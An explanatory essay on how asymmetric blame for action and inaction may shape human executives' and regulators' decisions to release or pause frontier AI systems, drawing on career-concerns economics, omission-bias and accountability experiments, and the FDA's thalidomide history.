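# Asymmetric blame for action and inaction in frontier AI deployment and pause decisions

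## Harmful release and needless delay: how blame can tilt the choice

Asymmetric blame means that a person is blamed more for one mistake than for the opposite mistake. It can arise wherever someone controls the release of something powerful whose effects are uncertain, such as a drug regulator reviewing an application, a space agency setting a launch date or an aircraft maker introducing a new model. In artificial intelligence, the executives and directors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide whether to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems of its day, and whether to pause. Pausing means stopping the training, testing or release of a system until some condition is met.

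People who decide whether to release or pause an AI system can err in two ways. A *harmful release* is launching, approving or continuing something that then does serious harm that waiting would have prevented. *Needless delay* is holding back or stopping something that would have done more good than harm. Either mistake mostly harms other people. The consequences for the decider's reputation, income and career may not be proportional to that harm. Some people suspect that leaders of AI companies suffer less for a harmful release than for needless delay, and that the opposite is true of drug regulators, who have a reputation for caution.

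### Four outcomes and who sees them

A developer can release a model or wait, and the model can be harmful or safe. These four outcomes differ a good deal in who ever learns of them.

| | The system would do serious harm | The system would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Harmful release. Victims, reporters, courts and investigators see it. | Successful launch. Users and investors see it, and the decider gets credit. |
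| **Wait** | Averted disaster. Almost nobody sees it. | Needless delay. Those who would have benefited seldom know it; investors, staff and rivals may notice the lost ground. |

The two outcomes in the bottom row look much the same from outside, because in both a company held something back and nothing seemed to happen. The people a delay saved do not know it, so they cannot thank anyone, and most of the people hurt by a needless delay do not know it either. The private cost of waiting, such as a missed quarterly target or a lost customer, remains visible. A company has many people watching for that cost, while a regulator has fewer because it sells nothing.

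### A threshold for release

Suppose that releasing a system causes harm of size H with probability p, and that waiting prevents the harm but causes a certain loss of size D. Someone who counted every loss to everybody would release when the expected harm is smaller than the loss from waiting, or pH < D. The numbers here and below are invented. With H = 100 and D = 5, release is right when p is below 5%.

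The calculation is different for the decider personally. Let *a* be the chance of *attribution*, meaning that a harm is traced to a particular decision and person. Let *B* be the decider's personal loss if that happens, and *C* the decider's personal loss from delay. A decider who considered only these stakes would compare *p* × *a* × *B* with *C*, and would release at any risk up to *C*/(*aB*).

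An executive at a company where many people worked on the product might have a = 0.25, B = 40 and C = 2. The threshold is then 2/(0.25 × 40), or 20%, which is four times as high as it should be. At a 10% chance of harm this executive goes ahead, although the expected harm is 10 and the loss from waiting would have been 5. A regulator who must sign the approval might have a = 0.9 and the same B of 40, but lose almost nothing from delay, so that C = 0.36. The threshold is then 0.36/(0.9 × 40), or 1%. At a 3% chance of harm the regulator refuses, and society loses 5 from the delay to avoid an expected harm of 3.

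The same formula yields both biases, even though the loss from being blamed is identical in the two cases. The executive expects to bear 10% of the harm (aB/H) and 40% of the cost of delay (C/D), while the regulator expects to bear 36% of the harm and about 7% of the cost of delay. Decision-makers release too readily when their share of the cost of delay exceeds their share of the harm, and wait too long when it is smaller. In the model, the executive would stop at exactly 5% if attribution were certain, and the regulator would move up to 5% if its personal cost of delay were five times as high.

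B has a ceiling, because people can lose their job, fortune and reputation only once, but H may not have one. This difference matters more as the stakes grow. If H rises from 100 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the right threshold drops to 0.05%, while the executive's stays at 20%.

The model leaves out a lot. Most deciders care about the public harm for its own sake, which pulls their threshold back towards the right one. Waiting may only postpone a harm. Blame also depends heavily on the *default*, the course that continues if nobody decides otherwise, because observers tend to see departing from it as acting. Approving a new drug is an act because the drug stays off the market until someone approves it, whereas cancelling is the act when a product has an announced launch date and will go out unless someone stops it. The default alone does not settle which way *a* and B move, because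 psychologists have found that people tend to judge harm by action more harshly than equal harm by inaction (omission bias), but also that under some conditions people regret inaction more than action (the inaction effect).

### Careers, and the trouble with stopping

Economists have a more developed account of B and C under the name of career concerns, meaning that people consider how a decision will affect what employers, investors and peers believe about them. The standard starting point is *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999). In its model, nobody knows a manager's ability for certain. The market infers it from performance and sets future wages accordingly, so the manager has a reason to influence what the market infers. The manager wants a return on reputation while the firm wants a financial return, and the two may be only weakly related. Career motives can therefore help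 or hurt the firm, depending on how closely those returns are aligned.

Later models differ on the direction of the distortion. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, found that managers who are building a reputation tilt towards relatively safe projects. That counts against any simple claim that ambition favours launching. But the theory predicts the opposite distortion when managers decide whether to abandon a project they have already chosen.

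Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *The Culture of Overconfidence*, model a leader who receives private news about a project already under way. Continuing costs c and yields v if the project is good, so it is worthwhile for society when the chance of success is above c/v. Continuing also shows the public whether the project was good. If the leader stops, observers never find out, and can infer only that the leader thought the project bad enough to drop.

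In another invented example, c/v is 50%, and the leaders who stop below that point put their chances of success at 25% on average. Observers cannot tell these leaders apart, so they treat each as a 25% case. A leader whose private estimate is 45% therefore does better for their reputation by continuing and being judged on the result, even though society would prefer them to stop. Once observers expect leaders to continue in such cases, they assume that anyone who stops must have had very bad news, so stopping damages a leader's reputation even more. Observers who think the leader is overconfident draw an even harsher conclusion, whether or not they are right about the overconfidence.

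This is a formal version of the averted disaster that leaves no trace, because a leader who stops gives up the evidence that would have shown the decision was sound. Halac and Kremer (2016) describe a similar pressure, in which a manager puts off quitting a project because admitting failure would hurt the manager's reputation. But continuing exposes the truth, so in Bhaskar and Thomas's model even a leader obsessed with reputation cancels when the news is bad enough. Their result also assumes that each gain in reputation is worth as much as the last. A leader who already has a good reputation and mainly fears losing it would lean towards stopping.

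### Failing alone and failing in company

A decision-maker's reputation also depends on what others did. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may ignore what they privately know and copy one another's investments, which is rational for their careers but inefficient for society. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain the mechanism with two managers who decide on the same investment, one after the other. Able managers see the same informative signal, poor ones see noise, and neither manager knows which kind they are. If they make the same choice and it turns out wrong, their employer can blame an unlucky signal that able managers shared. If the second manager departs from the first's choice and is wrong, he looks like the one who saw noise.

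The size of the effect is easy to work out for an invented case. Let half of all managers be able, let able managers' signals be right 80% of the time and poor managers' 50%, and let good and bad investments be equally common. An employer who takes each choice as an honest report of the manager's signal will then revise the chance that Omar is able as follows:

| | Omar was right | Omar was wrong |
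|---|---|---|
| **Omar chose as Ruth did** | 65% | 46% |
| **Omar chose differently** | 53% | 13% |

Omar loses four points if he fails with Ruth and thirty-seven if he fails alone. He also gains less from being right alone than from being right with her, because disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is not able. Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarizes this result as "Share the blame" in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides.

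Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able managers to make correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a reply with the same title, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, that it generally does not. Suppose the signals are independent, and that after Ruth invests the odds favour success. Omar then looks cleverest if he backs the likelier outcome, whatever his own signal was. Independence removes this incentive only when the starting odds take one exact value. Herding for reputation can therefore arise under more conditions than Scharfstein and Stein thought. But Omar might also copy Ruth because he learns something true about the investment from her choice, and an outsider would have trouble telling which motive he had.

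An AI company is in Omar's position when its rivals have released similar systems and its own tests have turned up something worrying. If it also releases and the whole class of systems proves dangerous, the chief executive can say that the rest of the industry made the same error. If it pauses and the systems prove safe, the chief executive alone made the error. In the threshold model, the rivals' releases lower the expected blame for harm and make delay worse for the executive personally. Both effects raise the executive's threshold. Being proved right does not make up for this. When Omar succeeded alone, his standing moved by only three points.

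Herding reinforces whatever the first movers did, whether they released or held back. If its rivals had all held back, a company that launched would risk being wrong alone. The analogy with investment is weakest where harm is easy to trace. Two fund managers who buy the same bad stock have made the same mistake, but a product injury usually involves only one company's product, and a court can name that company. Companies can more easily share blame for a diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read.

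In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found that dismissal depended more on performance for younger fund managers than for older ones. The younger managers also held more conventional portfolios, as the theory predicts. The data cover only one industry from 1992 to 1994. Bikhchandani and Sharma caution that most empirical work on herding measures only whether decisions cluster, without testing why.

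### Stock and pay

Pay can add to C directly. Stock options give a chief executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so they gain value when the share price rises and cost the holder nothing when it falls. Boards adopted them partly because they expected chief executives, with so much of their own income and standing at risk, to be too cautious. In the model, options raise the personal cost of delaying a profitable launch but do little to raise the personal cost of harm.

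*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) tested this on product safety. William Gilroy's 2015 article for the University of Notre Dame gives the details. The study covered 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, from 2004 to 2011. Companies were more likely to recall a product in a given year if options had made up a larger share of their chief executive's pay over the previous two years. The link was strongest among recently appointed chief executives and nearly absent among founders.

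This is a correlation, and a board that wants fast growth may choose both option-heavy pay and riskier products. A recall is also much smaller than the harms at issue in frontier AI. Given the exception for founders, we may learn little from option pay about chief executives like Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both co-founded their companies. Boards have since moved away from options, which fell from around half of chief executives' total pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15 to 20% by 2015. Restricted shares, which partly replaced them, do lose value when a risky decision goes wrong.

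Executive pay tied to the share price can reward launches even if the pay contract doesn't mention them. Brandenburger and a co-author showed that managers who care about the current price may make the choice the market expects, even when they have better information. According to Bikhchandani and Sharma, pay that depends on beating a rival or an index similarly draws a manager's choices towards those of the benchmark. If investors expect a launch, or the rivals used as the benchmark have already launched, these incentives penalise an executive immediately for waiting. If investors expect caution, the same incentives penalise launching.

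### The informal version

Two essays that circulate on internet forums make a related point without the algebra. *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (Dhyani, 2015) describes a widespread habit of blaming people for any problem they observe or interact with, even if they make it slightly better. In one example, a marketing firm paid 13 homeless volunteers in Austin, Texas, $20 a day to carry WiFi hotspots during a 2012 festival, and the volunteers also got donations. The press covered the firm furiously but ignored everyone who had done nothing for the homeless that day.

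*Asymmetric Justice*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, builds on that essay by imagining justice as a points system. In the symmetric version, good acts earn points and bad acts lose them. In the asymmetric version, which Mowshowitz thinks many people hold without noticing, only bad acts count. Anyone who does enough things will eventually do a bad one, so the safest way to keep a clean record is to do very little.

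A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Dhyani's essay found it too combative and wanted it to consider what might be right about the habit it criticizes. Dhyani partly agreed and said the essay began as a private argument against a fear of getting involved. A commenter on the original essay gave a more substantive reason why suspicion of people who benefit is sometimes justified: a firm that profits from a problem while easing it gains a reason to keep the problem going.

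Unlike in the threshold model, the asymmetry in the essays always runs against the person who acts, so they predict too much inaction. They have no counterpart to C, what the decider personally loses by waiting, and for a company with investors and rivals C can be the larger term. The essays are also about people who could have stayed out of the matter. An AI company that has trained a powerful model is already involved, and by Dhyani's account observers could blame it for releasing the model, for withholding it, or for having built it.

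Theory alone does not show whether blame pushes decision-makers toward release or toward a pause. That has to be worked out for each actual decision, because it depends on how easily others can trace a harm to the people in charge, what those people stand to lose if that happens, what they lose by waiting, and which course will go ahead if they do nothing.

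## Experiments on blame for acting and for doing nothing

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people judge someone more harshly for causing a harm than for letting it happen. Most of their experiments use short stories in which one character acts and another does nothing, with the same bad result. The findings are relevant to the size of the personal loss in the threshold model, because releasing an AI system usually looks like an act and holding one back often looks like doing nothing.

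### Omission bias

The best-known of these stories comes from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). John, a good amateur tennis player, has reached a club final against Ivan Lendl, who is far better than he is and allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne. In one ending, he recommends the dressing and Lendl orders it. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John doesn't warn him. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins the match. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect a neighbour. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and they charge an innocent driver.

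John has the same aim and gets the same result whether he speaks or stays silent, so the researchers argue that the two endings are morally equivalent. They asked 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate how immoral each ending was on a 100-point scale. In the tennis story, 65% rated silence as less bad than recommending the dressing, and in the accident story, 68% rated silence as less bad than lying. Only one person rated silence as worse. Among those who saw a difference, the gap averaged about 28 points. Psychologists call this difference in judgment *omission bias*, and they also use the term for preferring to let harm happen over causing it. Many participants explained that John had not really caused the stomach ache if Lendl chose the dressing himself. Spranca and colleagues reply that John could have prevented it by warning him, and that this is what should count.

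John is a villain, and someone deciding on a risky release usually isn't. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to that situation. Forty-eight people considered a patient whose infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. They judged the choice as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official. Most answers favoured treating, the less risky option, but 13% of the comparisons favoured doing nothing. When the researchers swapped the two numbers, so that treating became the riskier option, only 2% favoured it. One participant who preferred not to treat conceded that treatment carried slightly less risk, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". The bias was common in judgements of John but much rarer in this choice.

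Participants in these experiments saw the endings next to each other, and critics suspected that the comparison itself had produced the difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and accident stories with 313 American online workers, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They registered their plan before collecting data so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants again rated harmful action as more immoral than harmful inaction, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other, and would award the victim more compensation for it, by 0.53 and 0.40. Participants also thought that the characters who acted had intended the harm more. That may explain part of the gap, because someone who reads only about John's silence has less reason to think it was deliberate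 than someone who reads about him making a recommendation.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around their average. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and the difference is 0.45 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who judged the action would then be harsher than a randomly chosen person who judged the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect is large enough to matter to someone who expects many people to judge them, but many people still condemn the omission just as strongly.

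Researchers who pooled 49 effects from 21 samples also arrived at 0.45, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.77 (54% to 71% on the same measure). Effects were stronger for morality and blame than for people's own decisions. There were hints in some statistical tests that journals had published strong results more readily than weak ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

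*The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) offers an explanation for the difference between blame and choice. It argues that people choose omissions because they anticipate how others will judge them, so the pattern in choices follows from the pattern in blame. If that is right, a preference for doing nothing isn't a fixed trait, and the same decision-maker should prefer to act when observers would blame inaction more.

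### When doing nothing looks worse

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published a related finding about regret in 1982. In their scenario, Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both men now own shares in company A, and each learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with company B. A large majority of readers thought George would feel more regret. People expect more regret when a bad outcome follows a change than when it follows no change, which is called the *action effect*. Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to people finding it easier to imagine undoing something unusual, such as a switch, than to imagine having made a switch that never happened.

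That explanation assumes that doing nothing is the normal course. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), tested what happens when it isn't. In their first experiment, 165 Dutch students read about two football coaches whose teams both lost 3–0. Coach Steenland fielded three new players, while Coach Straathof left his team unchanged. The researchers varied what the students knew about the previous match and asked which coach would feel more regret.

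| Previous match | Students who chose the coach who made changes | Students who chose the coach who changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams won 4–0 | 50 | 5 |
| No information | 41 | 14 |
| Both teams lost 4–0 | 18 | 37 |

Changing the team after a win looked foolish, but after a loss two-thirds of the students expected the coach who did nothing to feel worse, which is the *inaction effect*. A second experiment, with 75 students, suggests that perceived responsibility explains this pattern. On a seven-point scale, students who knew of an earlier win rated the responsibility of the coach who made changes at 4.6 and that of the coach who made none at 2.9. After an earlier loss, the ratings were 3.2 and 5.2. Differences in responsibility accounted statistically for the differences in regret.

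The earlier loss also has to suggest that the team needs changing. In a third experiment, the two amateur teams had lost their previous game either to another amateur side or to a top professional club. After a loss to amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who changed nothing. After a loss to professionals, only about half did (27 of 50), since losing to a much stronger club is little reason to change the team.

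The inaction effect could make either releasing a model or waiting look negligent, depending on what kind of loss the AI company had already suffered. If its last model had injured people, releasing the next one with the same safeguards would look negligent. If a rival had just taken a large share of its customers, waiting would look negligent, because the loss that seemed to need a response would be commercial. Executives and the public may also disagree about which loss matters.

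Professionals also seem to feel pressure to act. Bar-Eli, Azar, Ritov and colleagues reported in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007) that goalkeepers facing a penalty kick nearly always dive to one side, although they would save more shots by staying in the middle. People expect a goalkeeper to dive, so one who stands still while the ball goes into the corner appears not to have tried.

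However, regret is an imperfect guide to blame. Jamison and colleagues also asked participants how much the characters in their stories regretted what they had done. Participants condemned silence less than action but expected slightly more regret after silence, possibly because people are reluctant to credit remorse to someone they think has done wrong. The coaches had done nothing immoral, so the inaction effect is more direct evidence of how people assign responsibility for an honest mistake than of how they would punish a culpable one.

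### Unusual choices

In most of these stories, the character who acts also does something unusual, so readers may be objecting to the action or to how unusual it is. Prentice and Koehler (2003), in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, separated the two in experiments with hundreds of mock jurors, one about medical malpractice and one about a negligent stockbroker. Jurors blamed and punished defendants more when a nontraditional treatment or portfolio turned out badly than when a traditional one turned out equally badly. Whether the defendant had acted or left things alone made essentially no difference.

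Baron and Ritov (2004) answered with a review and new data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. They found omission bias again, along with a normality bias that was too small to explain it. But they revised their explanation of omission bias. People seemed to respond mainly to whether someone had caused the harm directly or indirectly, and less to whether that person had acted. Individuals varied a good deal, and some showed the opposite bias, preferring harmful acts to harmful omissions. Baron and Ritov think omission bias deserves attention even if only a substantial minority of people have it.

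The two accounts predict different reactions to an AI release. If normality matters most, people will blame a company much less for a disaster if it ran the same tests as its rivals than if it skipped a customary one. This would reinforce the herding that economists predict from career concerns. If directness matters most, people will blame a developer less when a criminal uses its model to do harm than when the model does the harm unaided. Neither group of researchers studied a technology company, and both effects could operate together. Variation between individuals may matter more than either average, because a chief executive often answers to a handful of directors whose views could be far from typical.

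Blaming someone in a questionnaire also costs nothing. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) made people pay to assign blame, in experiments with 580 people in total. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could then press a green button to restore the victim's money, at a combined cost of 40. If they refused, a bystander could propose fines for anyone who had contributed to the harm, and the victim could accept or reject the proposal. The bystander and the victim split the cost of any fines.

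Players preferred to punish the person who had pressed red, but they still imposed substantial fines on those who had failed to press green. In another version, the harm required two acts but only one omission, so punishing the omission was the cheaper way to protect the group. Even then, the preference for punishing acts weakened only a little. Players who said it was equally fair to punish both kinds of behaviour were the most likely to do so. The asymmetry therefore persists when money is involved, although the largest possible fine for one person in the main laboratory experiment was worth less than three US dollars.

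Most of the other evidence comes from students and online workers who read a paragraph or two about strangers and judged them. These participants had no shares, jobs or friendships at stake. The stories also included information that real observers usually lack, such as the fact that John could have spared Lendl by speaking. Outsiders seldom notice a needless delay, so people may blame omissions even less in real life than in these experiments.

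### People in charge

Observers are less forgiving of an omission when the person had a duty to the victim. *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the person who suffered it, such as friend or stranger, superior or equal. The harm could come from lying or from deliberately withholding the truth. Participants generally judged the act worse than the omission, but the gap was smaller when the person's role carried more responsibility. In those cases, participants paid more attention to the outcome and less to how it had come about. Having done nothing would therefore reduce the blame on a chief executive less than it would for an ordinary employee.

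Delegating a decision may not reduce a manager's blame much either. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, asked 209 online participants about a technician and a manager who discuss a cheaper spare part that raises their company's emissions. In one version the manager decides to install it, and in the other the technician does. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician in both versions, and they blamed the manager about equally whoever decided. They blamed the technician only slightly more for deciding than for suggesting the part. When the part lowered emissions instead, the manager got less praise than the technician.

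This complicates the threshold model, in which working with many colleagues shielded the executive from blame. Here participants blamed the manager even though they knew someone else had made the decision. The result would raise the executive's expected loss from a harmful release and so favour caution. But both characters in the story say they don't care about the environment, and participants might have put less blame on a manager who had tried to prevent the harm. Nobody in the story disputed the cause of the harm either, whereas a company facing a lawsuit may be able to.

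### Which choice counts as the act

A frontier AI project has often been running for months before anyone proposes a pause. Continuing keeps things as they are, but it also takes work, money and signatures, so it isn't obvious whether observers will see a pause as an act or an omission.

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated acting from changing by adding two characters to the story of Paul and George. An investment manager asks Frank whether he objects to switching his shares to another company. Frank doesn't object, and ends up worse off. Henry gets a similar question, objects, keeps his shares and ends up worse off by the same amount. Frank's holdings changed although he did nothing, while Henry acted to keep his the same. Across this and four similar stories, 14 of 20 participants usually ranked Henry as feeling worse, and four usually chose Frank.

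A second experiment asked 50 people to choose between options they had earlier matched for value. Sometimes their choice changed when the researchers altered which option required an action, and 72% of those changes favoured the option that required none. Altering which option was the status quo produced no consistent preference. The outcome of doing nothing therefore mattered more than what people were used to. Ritov and Baron suggested requiring a decision either way, so that neither option benefits from needing no action.

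A prior commitment can still make people feel more strongly about changing course. In *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023) recruited 215 Iranians and compared two kinds of action, switching away from something already under way and starting something new. The main analysis used the 162 people who understood all the stories. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal emotion after acting and not acting, the average was 3.51 for characters who were already engaged and 3.21 for those who were not. People expected both regret and joy to be more intense after a switch.

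The researchers think that observers reward people who stick to a course of action, and they cite work by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022) in which decision makers who increased their commitment earned more trust. That fits the career-concerns models in which stopping a project damages a leader's reputation. The support is limited because the difference appeared in stories about jobs and university courses but not in those about investments, which are the closest to a business decision, or about going to a party during the Covid-19 pandemic.

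The pattern changes again when a project has received bad news. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project. Participants imagined being the vice president who had started a $10 million project to hide aircraft from radar. The company had spent half the money when another firm launched a much better version. Some participants were told the project would end unless they authorised more money, and others that it would continue unless they ordered a stop. The business case was the same in both versions, but omission bias would predict more support for continuing in the second, where continuing required no action.

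The results were the opposite. In the first experiment, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing required an action and 40 when stopping required one. Three further experiments showed smaller differences in the same direction, and the four together gave an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. Feldman and Wong attribute this to the inaction effect: people want to act after a setback, so they lean towards whichever option the wording presents as an action.

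They also tried a version with neither label. Of 101 participants, 93% said that ending the project would require an action, and 78% said that it would carry on if they did nothing. Participants split about evenly on whether continuing required an action. A later sample of students gave similar but less lopsided answers. Most people, then, see stopping as an act, but whether that discourages a pause depends on whether they have just had bad news.

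The finding also matters for how boards design their rules. If a project lapses unless the board renews it, renewal would look like the decisive option after a setback, and a board that felt it must do something might renew, even though the rule seems to favour caution. Ritov and Baron's suggestion would avoid this problem by asking directors to choose explicitly between stopping and continuing. Feldman and Wong used a single story throughout and warn against strong conclusions until others have tested the effect in different settings and in real decisions.

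### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). According to Spranca and colleagues, participants rated identical decisions as well made when the consequences were good and poorly made when they were bad, even though the participants had all the information the decision maker had.

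Few people defend judging a decision by its outcome once they notice they are doing it. Baron and Hershey had kept the good and bad outcomes far apart in their questionnaire. Spranca and colleagues put them side by side in the tennis and accident stories, and only eight of 57 participants in one story and six in the other rated the behaviour as worse when the plan had worked. All of these participants also showed omission bias. Observers of a real launch can't make this comparison because they see only one outcome. But when Jamison and colleagues showed each participant a single ending, the outcome clearly affected ratings of immorality in the accident story and had little effect in the tennis story.

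When a technology is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, outcome bias makes people who take risks with it look wiser than they are. Suppose a company makes ten releases, each with an independent 5% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that all ten go well is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A leader who wrongly approved all ten would therefore probably have a spotless record, which observers would take as a sign of good judgement. A leader who refused them would have no results to show. But when a release does go wrong, outcome bias makes even a careful decision look reckless, and fear of this could discourage launches that are worth the risk.

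### Having to answer for a decision

The experiment closest to a release decision is in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994). Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The researchers varied the drug's expected benefits and risk of side effects, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their judgement.

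Participants accepted a drug more readily when its benefits were higher and its risks lower. But risks put them off more if the drug was not already on sale, and also if they expected to have to justify their judgement. Accountable participants who considered a new drug with moderate or high risk were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. These participants also reasoned about the problem in more complex ways than others did.

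People weigh losses more heavily than gains, and accountable people also want to avoid blame from those who would suffer the losses. Tetlock and Boettger think these two tendencies strengthened each other. Approving a new drug creates victims who can say who harmed them. The researchers hesitate to call the result an error, because a choice that looks irrational if one counts only lives can look reasonable within another ethical or political framework, such as one in which officials must never introduce a new danger.

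This is strong evidence that blame can produce needless delay, and it supports the usual explanation of why drug regulators are cautious. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the participants had no investors to satisfy and no rival about to launch the same drug. They personally lost almost nothing by delaying, which puts them in the regulator's position in the threshold model. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with participants who would lose pay or status by waiting. The distinction between drugs on and off the market does apply to AI companies, which would probably find it easier to justify keeping a risky model available than releasing an equally risky new one.

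Accountability does not always lead to caution. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, told Beck (2017) that accountability virtually always influences how people decide, though not always for the better. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes three ways people respond to it. If they know what their audience thinks and have not committed themselves, they tend to adopt the audience's view. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they consider the question from more sides. If they have already taken a position, they look for ways to defend it. An executive who has announced a launch date has already taken a position, so demands for an explanation could make the executive more determined to go ahead.

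Thinking harder doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger gave people useful evidence for a prediction and sometimes mixed in irrelevant details. The details led people to make less extreme predictions, and accountability strengthened this effect. People who expected to justify themselves seem to have tried to use everything they were given. A safety team that hands its directors hundreds of pages could weaken a clear warning in the same way.

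Professionals' reactions to accountability also depend on their roles. *Do the Right Thing* compared how account staff and creative staff in advertising used market research to make predictions. Being held accountable led account staff to give the research more weight and creative staff to give it less. It also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. If safety researchers and product managers behave similarly, holding both groups accountable for a release would widen their disagreement and make each group more confident that it is right.

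The effects of accountability depend heavily on what people have to answer for. Under *process accountability* they must justify how they reached a decision, and under *outcome accountability* they answer only for how it turned out. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they decided, and whose views they don't know.

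Process accountability can also make it easier to stop. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had participants invest in a product that then did badly, and asked how much more money they would commit. Participants who expected others to evaluate how they made the decision committed less than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. Someone judged only on results has a reason to keep investing, because a late recovery would vindicate the original choice.

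Outcome accountability did better in a months-long forecasting tournament that Chang, Atanasov, Patil and colleagues reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, although process accountability helped people share useful knowledge. People can keep following a rule about good reasoning after it has stopped working, and forecasters who answer for accuracy have a reason to abandon it.

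Forecasters answer many questions and soon find out whether they were right. A chief executive makes only a few major release decisions, serious harms are rare, and an averted disaster can't be observed. Outcome accountability therefore rests on little evidence. A board that reviews the executive's reasoning could at least give credit for a sound decision to wait, provided that the executive doesn't already know which answer the board wants to hear.

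## Drug regulators: thalidomide, AIDS drugs and the cost of waiting

The participants in Tetlock and Boettger's simulated drug approval lost almost nothing by delaying. Many economists think real regulators also lose little by delaying, and they usually cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the country. The FDA's history supports this view for some periods and some diseases, but the agency has also hurried to approve drugs when delay began to hurt the agency itself.

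### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application from Richardson-Merrell, an American company that wanted to sell thalidomide. Many pregnant women in Europe took the drug, a German sedative, for morning sickness. Kelsey was the newest reviewer, and her supervisors wanted to give her something simple. In her oral history for the FDA, she remembered their reasoning as "There will be no problems with sleeping pills."

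At that time the FDA had sixty days to object to an application. If it missed the deadline, the drug was automatically approved and the company could start selling it. The default therefore favoured release, and Kelsey had to act repeatedly to keep thalidomide off the market. Each of her letters had to list specific deficiencies, and she signed each one.

The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application with Kelsey also found gaps. Kelsey mainly objected that Merrell's claims went well beyond its clinical evidence, which consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. Merrell sent more evidence, which she also found inadequate. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked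 Merrell for more proof of safety, including in pregnancy, because a drug that hurt an adult's nerves after a few months might also harm a fetus exposed for as long. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy.

Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, telephoned and visited Kelsey and went to her superiors. The company had hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas 1960, the best season for sedatives, and was still waiting as the next Christmas approached. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote that the company had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly. Murray thought the letter slightly libellous. That September Merrell brought its clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA. Kelsey found such meetings an ordeal, because the company chose people who would support it and thought the agency obstructive. The criticism ended when someone asked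 whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and it became clear that nobody had the data.

On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. More than 2,500 German babies had severe defects, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The United States had 17 cases, where Merrell had given the drug to many more doctors for trial use than the FDA realised.

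President Kennedy gave Kelsey the President's Award for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service in 1962. The Independent calls it the highest honour a civil servant can receive and credits her work with helping to bring about the Kefauver-Harris Amendment that October. The new law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. It also ended automatic approval, so drugs were no longer released by default.

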